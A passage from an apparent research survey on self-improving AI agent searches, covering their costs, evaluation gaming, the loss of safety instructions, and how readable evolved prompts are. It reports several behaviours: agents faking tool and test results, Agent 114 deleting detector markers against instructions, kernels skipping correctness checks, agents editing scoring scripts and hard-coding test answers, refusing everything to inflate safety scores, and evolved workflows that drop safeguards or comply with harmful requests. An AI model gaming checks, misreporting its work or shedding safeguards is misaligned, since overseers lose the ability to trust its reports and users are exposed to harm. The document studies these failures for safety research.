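| Diagnosing failures | 5 | 3 |
| Comparing records across the population | 0 | 160 |
| Total | 2,786 | 698 |

The extra analysis was worth its cost because the resulting agents finished their tasks with much less work. In the main SWE-bench runs, attempts with records longer than 500,000 characters fell from 158 to 45. Such attempts are especially expensive because an agent usually resends its whole history to the model at every step.

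The saving in money is probably smaller than in tokens. PCE used DeepSeek Pro for the comparisons and DeepSeek Flash for the tasks, and Pro's tokens presumably cost more. The totals also count text that the provider had stored from an earlier call, which providers often sell at a discount. However, the savings appeared in two Polyglot comparisons, so they are unlikely to come from one unusually wasteful GEA run.

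### What falling prices change

In 2024, Hu and colleagues noted that a newer model, GPT-4o mini, was better than GPT-3.5 and cost less than a third as much, so a new ADAS run could cost about a third of the original. If the price of running the DGM's models fell to a tenth, its SWE-bench run would cost $2,200. For the original $22,000, researchers could then repeat the search ten times and measure how much its results vary. Or they could give each agent ten times as many attempts, which would cut the standard error of its score to about a third.

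If the prices of designing and running agents all fall by the same factor, the break-even point $n^*$ stays the same, because the numerator and denominator of its formula shrink together. An agent whose running cost rises faster than its accuracy still never breaks even by that measure. Lower prices help more when a correct answer has a fixed value, such as the $1 in the earlier example, because the search then costs less relative to its benefit.

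Lower prices also do little to shorten a search. An agent working on a software task has to wait for the result of each command before deciding what to do next, so more computers can run different tasks at once but not the steps within a task. Even with unlimited computers, a round takes at least as long as the edit plus the slowest task. Testing in stages saves money but can add time, since the second stage can't start until the first has finished.

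The DGM ran its 80 rounds two at a time, so 40 pairs of rounds had to run one after another. If every task took an agent a full day, the search would take at least 40 days, even if the models were free. Running more rounds at once would shorten the search, but fewer improvements could then build on earlier ones. This would matter less for ADAS-style searches, because El and colleagues found that ignoring earlier designs did no harm. A program could therefore write and test all 30 agents at once. The DGM's best agent, however, had ancestors from rounds 4 and 56, so it depended on successive changes.

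Faster models shorten the thinking between commands, but they don't speed up compilers or test suites. A provider's rate limits can also delay a search, and Zhang and colleagues chose o3-mini for Polyglot partly to avoid Claude's limits. Stopping slow attempts keeps rounds short, and Fu and colleagues allowed at most 30 minutes for each Terminal-Bench task during the search. However, such a limit favours agents that work quickly over agents that would solve more tasks if given longer.

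## Cases where a search gamed its own evaluation

A search favours changes that raise the score, whether or not they make the agent better. Some false gains are luck, and a repeat test usually exposes them. Others come from code that exploits a weakness in the scoring, and these persist in repeat tests because the exploit works every time. Offspring also inherit the exploit with the rest of the code. Researchers call such exploitation evaluation gaming, reward hacking or objective hacking.

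### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the DGM to fix a fault in how its agents used tools. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log from a Django task, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why they were so fast, although no tests had run.

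This fault came from the foundation model, not from selection, and the search was supposed to remove it. Accounts of the experiment often confuse it with what happened next, as if an agent had evolved to fake test results.

To detect invented results, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into its log whenever it really used a tool. A separate function then searched the model's own text for these markers, which could appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for not inventing tool use and, only if it earned that point, up to one more for using tools in every model call. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

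In a run of 150 rounds, Agent 96 achieved the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached the perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the detector used, despite instructions not to change them, so the model could go on inventing results undetected.

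The edit looks harmless, like one a programmer might make to tidy the code. It replaced three marked log entries with one structured record of the tool's name, input and result, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The experiment doesn't show whether the model that wrote the edit foresaw its effect on the score. Whether it did makes no difference to the search, because the agent gets the same high score either way.

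Agent 96 shows that a solution can closely resemble gaming the evaluation. It deletes invented calls, which also removes text that the detector would have flagged, yet Zhang and colleagues count this as a real, if partial, solution. One reason to agree is that deleting a false result can stop it from misleading the agent's later steps, while removing the markers leaves the false result in place. The score could not distinguish the two, so someone had to read the code.

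The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no rates. Hiding the functions did not prevent gaming here, because the agents could still edit the code containing the markers, and the instruction to leave the markers alone drew attention to them.

### Private tests in the main runs

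The main SWE-bench runs had a different weakness. The model that diagnosed the coding agents' failures, o1, was given the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. The agents were not given these tests, but o1's diagnosis could in principle have included the answer, and the agent could have written it into its own code.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that an agent had memorised answers to particular tests. They also argue that memorised answers would not have helped with other models and tasks, yet the agent that evolved on SWE-bench did about twice as well on Polyglot as the starting agent.

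Memorised answers could also explain only a small part of the DGM's gain. Each diagnosis covered one failed task, so a lineage of ten modifications could have picked up at most ten answers. On 200 tasks, ten answers would add 5 percentage points, while the DGM gained 30.

More subtly, the private tests may have led o1 to propose features that suit what SWE-bench usually checks. This influence is harder to rule out, because such features would look general and a search for memorised answers would miss them. The researchers could have avoided the problem by leaving the private tests out of the prompt, or measured it by testing the final agent on SWE-bench tasks that had never appeared in a diagnosis.

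### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI, which also took part in the DGM project, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It used a language model to translate machine-learning code into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and then used evolutionary search to make them faster. The search changed the kernels but not the agent that wrote them. Sakana claimed that the kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

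Outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed the problem in a statement quoted in the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it skip the check in a number of cases, and it could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks.

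Sakana strengthened the evaluation and began revising its paper and results. It also apologized to readers for the oversight, according to a copy of its statement, dated 21 February, on the Scrapbox notes page *AI CUDA Engineer*.

A kernel that doesn't have to produce the right answer can skip much of the work and run extremely fast, so a search for speed will select this kind of exploit over any real improvement. Sakana's own tests missed it, and outsiders found it because they could examine the kernels.

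### How often a higher score means a real improvement

Single cases don't show how common the problem is. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), at the company Weco AI, tried to measure how often it happens in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Despite the title, the agents repeatedly improved a separate program, not themselves. They used a public score to decide which version to build on, and the researchers checked the results with a private score.

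The study used two kinds of task:

- For 43 graphics-processor kernels from KernelBench, the public score was the kernel's speed when run alone. The private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used the kernel.
- For 10 optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the public score came from a small set of test cases and the private score from the full set.

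Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every task for 100 steps, with three runs of each set-up. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private score did not. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the runs on optimisation problems.

The study measures how often the public score was misleading. This includes both deliberate exploits and legitimate changes that failed to carry over, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the kernels were exploits. Some changes were useless for the real purpose, such as turning off the calculation of gradients, which a network needs in order to learn. But a kernel could also run faster on its own and make no difference to training because it accounts for little of the total time. On the optimisation problems, the label mostly covers programs that fitted the public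 test cases too closely.

On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a real gain widened from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the search makes most of its real improvements early and then increasingly selects changes that help only the public score. Part of the increase may occur simply because a task can count as reward hacking only once its public score has improved, and more tasks reach that point as the search goes on.

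The researchers also tried asking the model to look for signs of gaming in the history of its search. If it found any, later prompts included a warning.

| When the model reviewed its search | Reward hacking on kernels | Reward hacking on optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
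| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so it may be partly due to chance. Reviewing each new best score gave the best result on kernels and the worst on the optimisation problems. The review didn't change how the search chose programs, so a gamed program with a high public score kept its advantage.

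### Why selection can spread a rare exploit

A search makes many attempts and looks for the highest score, so even a rare exploit has a good chance of appearing. If one edit in 100 games the score, a run of 80 rounds with one edit per round has a $1 - 0.99^{80}$, or 55%, chance of producing at least one such edit, and a run of 150 rounds has a 78% chance.

Selection then gives the exploit more chances to spread. Suppose a DGM archive holds 20 agents that don't exploit the evaluation, each with a score of 0.4 and one working child, and a new agent scores 0.9 by exploiting it. Under the DGM's selection formula, the new agent has a 27% chance of becoming the next parent, compared with 5% if the program chose at random. If it has a child that inherits the exploit and the same score, the chance that one of the two becomes the next parent rises to 35%. Later edits may also make real improvements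 to these agents, which makes the exploit harder to separate from the useful changes.

The DGM does not choose agents with perfect scores as parents. If that rule also applied in the side experiment, agent 114's perfect score would have kept it from having descendants, though it would still have been the search's top result. An agent whose exploit raised its score without making it perfect could still be chosen as a parent.

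The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants' results. This corrects for lucky scores but not for exploits, because the descendants inherit the exploit and their results then seem to confirm that the lineage is strong.

The evidence that selection makes gaming worse in practice is mixed. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had coding agents build 30 systems, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked whether they worked together. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests under all three search strategies, including one that kept revising the latest version and returned the last one without selecting by score. For Codex, another coding agent, the gap was largest when the search always kept the version with the best visible score, but for OpenCode that strategy did better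 than a tree search.

Much of the gap therefore came from how the agents wrote code when they could see the tests, and did not require selection. Many of the failures were incomplete work rather than tricks, although one "compiler" was 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised test inputs. These searches changed programs but not the agents, so none of them measured how an exploit spreads through generations of agents that edit themselves.

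### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Agent 114 could defeat its detector because its own code produced the evidence that the detector used. A separate program between the agent and the model provider could have recorded the real tool calls instead. The agent could then have rewritten its log without changing its score.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this kind of separation with agents that train small machine-learning models. An agent could inflate its reported result by changing the scoring script or reading the test data during training. The researchers compared four set-ups: no protection, a clean copy of the scoring script kept outside the agent's workspace, a block on reading test data, and both protections together. Scripted attacks always succeeded against the first three, because each protection alone left the other route open, but none succeeded against both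 together.

When agents worked unscripted and weren't told to cheat, they changed the scoring script in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Scoring with the outside copy kept all of these changes from affecting the result, but made the median run 25–31% longer. The 50% rate may be a poor guide to how other agents behave. The models were small, and the experiment used two simple agent designs equally often, so one design may have changed the script every time and the other never. The outside copy helps regardless of the rate, because changing the script in the workspace can't alter the copy.

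Telling a model not to cheat is much less reliable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Under the original prompt, the model gamed its task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only the methods the designer intended. Agent 114 also went against an explicit instruction when it removed the markers.

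Hiding the tests becomes less effective as models improve. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. An agent that can find the answer may not need the tests. That month, the company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, and judged that 63% of the successful repairs had retrieved a known fix. If agents can look up fixes this way, a search could favour scaffolds that are better at finding them. The DGM's agents had limited network access, which made this harder.

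### Held-out tests and model judges

A common precaution is to hold back some tests and check whether the solution passes them too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this with asking a language model to judge the code. The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

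Nine problems were ambiguous, with tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. On the other 145, outright gaming was rare. Codex wrote test answers into its code on 0.7% of problems and Claude Code on 2.1%, while Gemini CLI altered a test file on 0.7%. On the ambiguous problems, the agents wrote test answers into their code 22% to 44% of the time. Those rates represent only two to four problems per agent, but they suggest that unfair tests encourage gaming. This matters for searches that use SWE-bench Verified, which also contains unfair tests.

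The held-out tests added little. On the unambiguous problems, three gamed solutions passed the visible tests. The held-out tests caught two, but also flagged four legitimate attempts that had missed an unusual case or run too slowly. Claude Code sometimes wrote a shortcut that worked for most of a problem's tests without solving the problem in general, and three of these passed both sets of tests. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so a shortcut that worked on one set could easily work on the other.

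Gabor and colleagues found the model judge highly effective in clear cases. Their evidence on gaming that the judge missed is less complete, because people reviewed the solutions that at least one method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest. The judge's task was also easier than judging the DGM, because it read one short solution to a stated problem, where a list of test answers stands out. Recognising the exploit in agent 114 would require connecting an ordinary-looking change to the log with a detector elsewhere that the change would disable.

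Zhao and colleagues' private scores are still useful despite these results. EvilGenie held back more tests of the same kind, while Zhao and colleagues used each kernel in a training run. A test closer to the code's intended use can expose a shortcut that would pass any number of tests of the original kind.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users of AlphaEvolve, Google's search for better algorithms, to check the winning programs on held-out data after the search. It also recommends fixed random seeds, which make each test repeatable and stop a program from winning through a lucky draw. But the search can adapt to those particular random numbers, so the check on held-out data is still necessary.

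### Selecting agents by hidden scores

Held-out data can also guide the search itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, evolved an agent that writes and improves code for AI research tasks. The agent saw only a public score while working on a task, and the search used a private score to decide whether to keep the new version. The search would therefore tend to reject an agent that fitted its solutions too closely to the public score.

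The run lasted eight days and accepted seven of 99 proposed improvements. Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on kernel tasks that the search had not used. The starting agent gamed 55% of 38 test cases, an agent from the middle of the run gamed 39%, and the final agent gamed 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years also gamed 39%.

This is the best sign so far that selection can reduce gaming, but it comes from one lineage and a small test. The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine cases, and the researchers don't know which changes caused it. One possible cause is an instruction, added during the search, that reminds the model of the private score and asks for robust solutions.

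The final agent had also patched a fault in one task's private scoring script, which crashed on every test case if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the scorer and did not exploit it. But the patch also protected the agent's own score, so selection could favour it without any preference for honest repairs. The patch shows that the agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran, and a harmful patch might have done so too.

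### Tracing an exploit through a lineage

The DGM records each agent's parent, code changes and scores, so Zhang and colleagues could trace agent 114's perfect score to the edit that removed the markers. If an exploit has already spread, such a record also shows which descendants may have inherited it. Researchers can then remove the exploit from those agents and retest them without discarding the whole search.

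The record of changes helps only if people examine it and can understand the changes. Reviewers could save effort by starting with sudden jumps in score, such as a perfect result after two modifications. This would miss small exploits and flag some real discoveries, since a good repair can also raise a score sharply. The program could keep an agent with an unexplained jump from becoming a parent until someone reviewed it, so that an exploit would not spread.

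## Whether selection keeps safety instructions

An exploit spreads because it raises the score. Many safety instructions don't raise the score, but they are part of the text and code that the search edits. For example, a coding agent's prompt might include an instruction to ask before deleting a file, or its code might check a user's permissions before acting. Whether such a safeguard lasts depends on how it affects performance on the tasks used for selection.

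If a safety instruction raises the score, selection keeps it. For example, an instruction to ask before deleting files might also stop an agent from destroying its own work, so versions without it would fail more tasks and have fewer descendants.

Selection works against a safety instruction that lowers the score. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that a safety instruction cut the success rate of attacks from 26.5% to 13.8%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. A benchmark with only harmless tasks would penalize the extra refusals without measuring the protection against attacks.

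If a safety instruction has no effect on the score, whether it survives depends on chance. For example, an agent never has to delete a customer's records in a programming exercise, so versions with and without a rule against it score the same. A model that shortens or reorganises the prompt may drop the rule, and selection won't favour versions that restore it.

### Loss by chance

If each edit has a 3% chance of removing a neutral instruction, and no later edit restores it, about 40% of lineages still have the instruction after 30 edits ($0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$). The 3% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

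| Chance of loss per edit | Still present after 10 edits | After 30 edits | After 80 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 45% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 9% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |

These edits are counted along one line of descent, which usually has far fewer edits than the search has rounds. The percentages are averages over many independent lineages, but within a single search, most of the later agents may descend from one successful ancestor. If the edit that gave this ancestor a better tool also dropped the safety instruction, all its descendants start without that instruction.

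*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured how often selection accepts an agent that has lost a safety instruction. The agent worked with notes that contained login details for several apps, and in some tasks the details belonged to another user. Four written rules guarded against using the wrong person's login. In most runs, the researchers deleted one randomly chosen rule in each of eight generations. The parent and child agents then attempted the same 40 tasks, about a tenth of which included another user's login details.

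When the search kept any child that solved more tasks than its parent, it accepted 48% of the deletions of safety rules. Five of six runs ended without adequate protection, and four of those had no rules left. When the search required a statistically significant improvement, it accepted 4% of the deletions and all six runs stayed protected. The deletions had hardly any real benefit. On new tasks, the final agents from the less strict search solved 35.8%, while the starting agent solved 40.0%.

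These runs forced a deletion in every generation, so they show how well selection catches the loss of a rule but not how often a model would delete one. In three further runs, So and colleagues used GEPA, the prompt search that learns from execution traces, without forced deletions. All the rules survived word for word, but two of the three final prompts had gained an instruction to log in with the stored details whenever needed. The model used in the search, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, still obeyed the rules. The weaker Qwen3-30B misused a login in 7 of 80 attempts with those two prompts, and never with the starting prompt.

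A rule can also look neutral because another rule does the same job. With DeepSeek, two of the four rules were each enough on their own, so deleting one of them caused almost no observable harm. The loss became visible when the researchers took final versions that were still safe with DeepSeek and ran them with Qwen3-30B. Versions from searches without the significance test misused logins in 30% of attempts, compared with 0.4% for versions from searches with the test.

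### Safeguards that cost points

A stricter test protects neutral safeguards, but it can't protect one that really lowers the score. So and colleagues approximate the chance that a search accepts a deletion as

$$P_{\text{simple}} \approx \Phi(z), \qquad P_{\text{significance}} \approx \Phi(z - 1.645), \qquad z = \frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

Here $g$ is the average gain in success from deleting the safeguard, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between child and parent on each task. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Suppose that deletion raises success by 5 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 0.5. With 40 tasks, the deletion passes the simple rule 74% of the time and the significance test 16% of the time. With 400 tasks, these rise to 98% and 64%. Adding tasks, which normally makes selection more reliable,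 therefore makes both rules more likely to remove the safeguard.

The researchers confirmed this in a simulated operations service, where an agent cleared out old cache entries and had to ask the owner first. Some owners never replied, so following this rule made the agent fail some tasks. When it failed about 15% of its tasks this way, the significance test kept all six runs protected with 20 tasks per comparison, but none with 40.

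A model that rewrites a prompt freely may also weaken a rule without deleting it, and checking that each rule is still present would miss this. In 18 runs, the researchers asked a model to make the scaffold cheaper to run. It rarely removed a whole rule, but when they tested the rewritten rules alone, those rules let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

Safeguards in code face the same pressure when the search rewards efficiency. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with programs that checked a user's permission on every request. Some edits saved money by reusing an earlier answer instead of repeating the check. These edits passed every test because the repeated check was unnecessary under the conditions tested. The researchers then introduced permissions that could depend on a change elsewhere in the system. The original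 program remained correct, but 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed to complete permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

An archive can prolong such a failure. In a second experiment, the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 of 48 searches, an unsafe program stayed in use because its old score still ranked it first, even though the archive contained a correct alternative each time. When the researchers rescored the stored programs on current tests, all 48 searches ended with a program that passed those tests. Three of these programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

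### Selecting for safety and capability together

If safety counts towards selection, a safeguard that was neutral or costly can become an advantage. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, tested this with multi-agent scaffolds, in which several calls to a model play different roles, such as debaters or reviewers. The search started with seven human designs taken from ADAS. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new scaffolds and GPT-4o mini ran them. Each of the 20 generations had four steps:

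1. Score the new scaffolds on one capability benchmark and one safety benchmark.
2. Group all the scaffolds found so far by the similarity of their names and code.
3. In each group, keep as possible parents the scaffolds on the Pareto front. A scaffold is on the front if no other in its group does better on one measure and at least as well on the other.
4. Have Claude change one parent or combine two, until there are ten new scaffolds.

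The Pareto front keeps both a very safe scaffold of moderate ability and a very capable one that is less safe, so researchers don't have to decide how much capability to give up for a given gain in safety.

Rosser and Foerster measured capability with DROP, MMLU and GPQA, each in a separate run. They measured safety with SaladData, a set of harmful questions reworded to get past a model's safeguards. A model judged the answers against a list of principles. They measured helpfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The table shows the scaffold they chose from each run for its combined results on 250 held-out questions per benchmark.

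| Run | Capability, best starting design | Capability, chosen scaffold | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The safest starting design scored 40.8 on safety, and the chosen scaffolds averaged 73.2. The paper reports this gain of about 32 percentage points as a 79.4% improvement. It also claims that capability stayed the same or improved, but the scaffold from the DROP run scored 16 points below the best starting design. The capability gains in the other two runs are within the margin of error.

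Claude's edits followed suggestions that the researchers had written, some of which were to add safety features, such as an agent that reviews the ethics of a decision. The experiment therefore shows that a search can improve safety when it both proposes and rewards safeguards, but it does not show how much the reward contributed.

Rewarding safety also encouraged evaluation gaming. One scaffold from the GPQA run scored 95.2 on safety but only 49.6 on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could raise their safety scores by refusing any question outside their field, and excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best. *Harmony Harness* (2026) makes this harder by counting a program as a success only if it both works and is secure, so a refusal scores nothing.

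When Rosser and Foerster selected for capability alone, the best scaffolds scored between 39.4 and 58.0 on safety, and the researchers saw no strong pressure toward higher or lower safety. But the starting designs were methods of reasoning, such as debate, so this run provides little evidence about whether selection would preserve a written safety rule. The safety scores also varied between experiments. A starting design that assigns roles to the model scored 18.0 in the main experiment, while its result in the adversarial experiment corresponds to about 54.

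That adversarial experiment rewarded both capability and unsafe answers, to expose weaknesses before a system's release. It found a scaffold slightly less safe than any starting design and about as capable as some of them.

### Fewer refusals without a deleted rule

A search can also make an agent less safe without removing any safeguard. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows. They started with a workflow in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered each question once, and ran 20 rounds of search on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They then gave requests for harmful code to the original workflow and the best evolved one.

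Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the agent produced harmful code for 83.1% of requests, up from 54.4%. The model's weights had not changed. The evolved workflow generated three answers and used an ensemble step to choose one, and this step could select a detailed harmful program over a safer, simpler one.

If a model refused 36.3% of the time, independently for each of the three answers, it would refuse all three only 4.8% of the time. An ensemble step that always picked an answer containing code when there was one would then refuse about as rarely as the evolved workflow did. But a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so the answers aren't independent, and the close match may be partly a coincidence.

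Choosing the most complete of three answers is sensible for programming problems, and nothing in the search rewarded treating harmful requests differently. Adding a safety instruction to the ensemble step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents also make several attempts and have a model choose among them, so they would be worth testing in the same way.

The result comes from one search with one model, which refused only about a third of the harmful requests to begin with. It doesn't show how often workflow searches have this effect. *Masked Erosion*, a related 2026 study, tests the loss of written rules, so it doesn't replicate the result.

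Shao and colleagues found a similar decline when an agent added to its memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised useful strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling the model to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The notes came from ordinary software repairs, so a search can weaken refusals without harmful examples.

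### Safeguards trained into the weights

One reply to these concerns is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and act carefully. The searches described here leave the model's weights fixed, so deleting a line from a prompt can't undo that training.

There is good evidence that losing a safety instruction does little immediate harm when a capable model already behaves as the instruction requires. So and colleagues removed a simulated shop assistant's instruction to ask for confirmation, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made. In another test, attacks that used hostile text to redirect the agent succeeded in only 6 of 240 runs with no written safeguard.

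But the scaffold affects how the model uses what it learned. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that models differed in how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones, while system prompts mainly changed how readily a model refused. A scaffold edit could therefore make a model refuse less often without much reducing its ability to recognise harmful requests. In the AFlow experiment, the ensemble step could also discard a refusal the model had produced.

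Human-built scaffolds vary widely in how they affect model safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with the models inside them. One agent, DrugAgent, raised the success rate of attacks by 70 percentage points with one model, while another, STELLA, left it unchanged. A third, CACTUS, reduced the rate from 56% to 36% with GPT-5.2.

Training also can't supply facts that exist only in the scaffold. A model may have learned not to use another person's account, but it still needs to be told whose login details it has. If an edit removes the owner's name from the scaffold's notes, the model may break the rule by accident.

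The reply does not apply to systems that train their own weights. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### Keeping safeguards out of the search

The simplest protection is to put safeguards where the search can't edit them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends this for deployed agents, because an agent that edits its own scaffold may remove its restrictions. In four runs, So and colleagues tested a version of this by restoring the safety text after every edit. The final agents kept all the rules and solved more ordinary tasks than agents from the other runs, which allowed free rewriting. However, one agent had gained a tip elsewhere in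 its prompt that discouraged extra account checks, which somewhat weakened the effect of the safety text even though the text was intact.

Another option is to test safety before accepting a new version. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each agent must complete before it can modify the next. To detect the loss of backup rules, So and colleagues removed each remaining rule in turn and accepted a new version only if the others still prevented harm. All six runs with the login task stayed protected and lost no ordinary performance. In the operations service, where the rules were burdensome to follow, agents selected with this test kept three rules but solved 35 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks.

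Such tests need repeating whenever the model, the permissions or the scaffold changes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on self-modifying agents in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on whether safety repairs last once the agent starts changing again.

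## Whether people can read what evolves

A person who reads each new version of an agent might notice a missing safety rule or an exploit that the tests didn't catch. This depends on whether they can understand the text, tell why it works, and find time to review it all. Most of the published prompts and code are readable, but explaining their effect on the score is often much harder, and a search can produce more material than people can check.

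### Readable prompts with unclear effects

Promptbreeder's best prompt for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was the single word "SOLUTION". Fernando and colleagues also print a long instruction that Promptbreeder evolved for the same problems. It tells the model to show its working, use correct notation, answer in full sentences, give examples and keep everything "neat and legible". Most people would expect this instruction to help, but the paper gives no score for it.

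Anyone can read both prompts, but reading them doesn't show which is better. It may also suggest the wrong explanation. An instruction to show all the working should help because the model then reasons in steps, but the paper gives the limit on the model's working as 30 tokens, or about 20 words. That leaves little room for full sentences and examples. (Some of the printed solutions are longer, so the limit can't have applied to every run.)

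The best prompts for other question sets are odder. Each contains two task-prompts, and the table quotes from one of them.

| Questions | From the best evolved prompt | Promptbreeder | Better Plan-and-Solve prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub, addition and subtraction | "You know what's cool? A million dollars." | 87.8% | 74.4% |
| SVAMP, short arithmetic stories | "visualise solve number" | 90.2% | 86.3% |
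| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | "Solve the multiple choice math word problem" | 85.4% | 77.9% |

The sentence about a million dollars comes after the model has done its working, when it only has to state the answer. It may have no effect, in which case selection would not have worked against it. The CommonsenseQA prompt is clear but wrong, since the questions aren't about maths. The researchers' description of the task contained the same mistake, and the search did not remove it.

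Readability is more useful when a prompt sets a policy. One evolved prompt for detecting hate speech includes a rule that humorous or satirical speech might not count as hate speech, even if its language is harmful. A reader can object to that rule without knowing how it affects accuracy.

### Why the text stays fluent

The scoring doesn't reward clear writing. Evolved prompts are mostly fluent because the language model that writes them learned from text people wrote for each other. In one GSM8K run, the mutation-prompts strengthened this tendency. The four that most often improved a task-prompt asked for a summary, a simplification or an explanation suitable for a child. They succeeded in 10% to 24% of attempts, compared with about 4% for two that only asked for "100 hints".

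Evolved text can be grammatical and still make no sense. In some Promptbreeder runs, a bundle also contains worked solutions, which the model sees before each question. Fernando and colleagues found that in these runs the solutions mattered most and the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense. After 1,600 mutations on AddSub, the two task-prompts were "The mutant" and "mutant", apparently left over from the label "INSTRUCTION MUTANT" that the program uses when it requests a new prompt. One of the solutions adds up seashells, but it opens with the controls for a computer game in which a mutant chases the player. The sentences about the game are grammatical but have nothing to do with the problem. This bundle scored 87.1%, almost the same as the best prompt without worked solutions.

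Prompts can also lose fluency when the mutation operator doesn't favour ordinary language. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes PromptQuine, an evolutionary search that starts with clear worked examples and prunes words from them. For instance, "The film was a delight from start to finish. Sentiment: positive" might become "film delight finish Sentiment positive" (an invented example). A 30-word text has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible prunings, and few of them are grammatical. If broken grammar doesn't lower the score, the search won't filter it out.

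PromptQuine's prompts became what the paper calls "gibberish", yet on several tasks they matched or beat leading methods for optimising prompts. Insisting on readable prompts may therefore sacrifice some performance. This result also means that readability depends on the mutation operator, so a team that switched operators could end up with unreadable prompts without any drop in the score.

Researchers can study an unreadable prompt by changing it and observing the effect. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) deleted and shuffled tokens in machine-generated prompts. It also shuffled ordinary prompts. For all but one of the models, the effect on the output differed significantly depending on whether the last token stayed in place. A plain English prompt can therefore owe part of its effect to a detail that few readers would consider. For example, Fernando and colleagues print "SOLUTION" with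 an extra closing quotation mark, which could matter as much as the word if it is part of the prompt.

### Reading an evolved program

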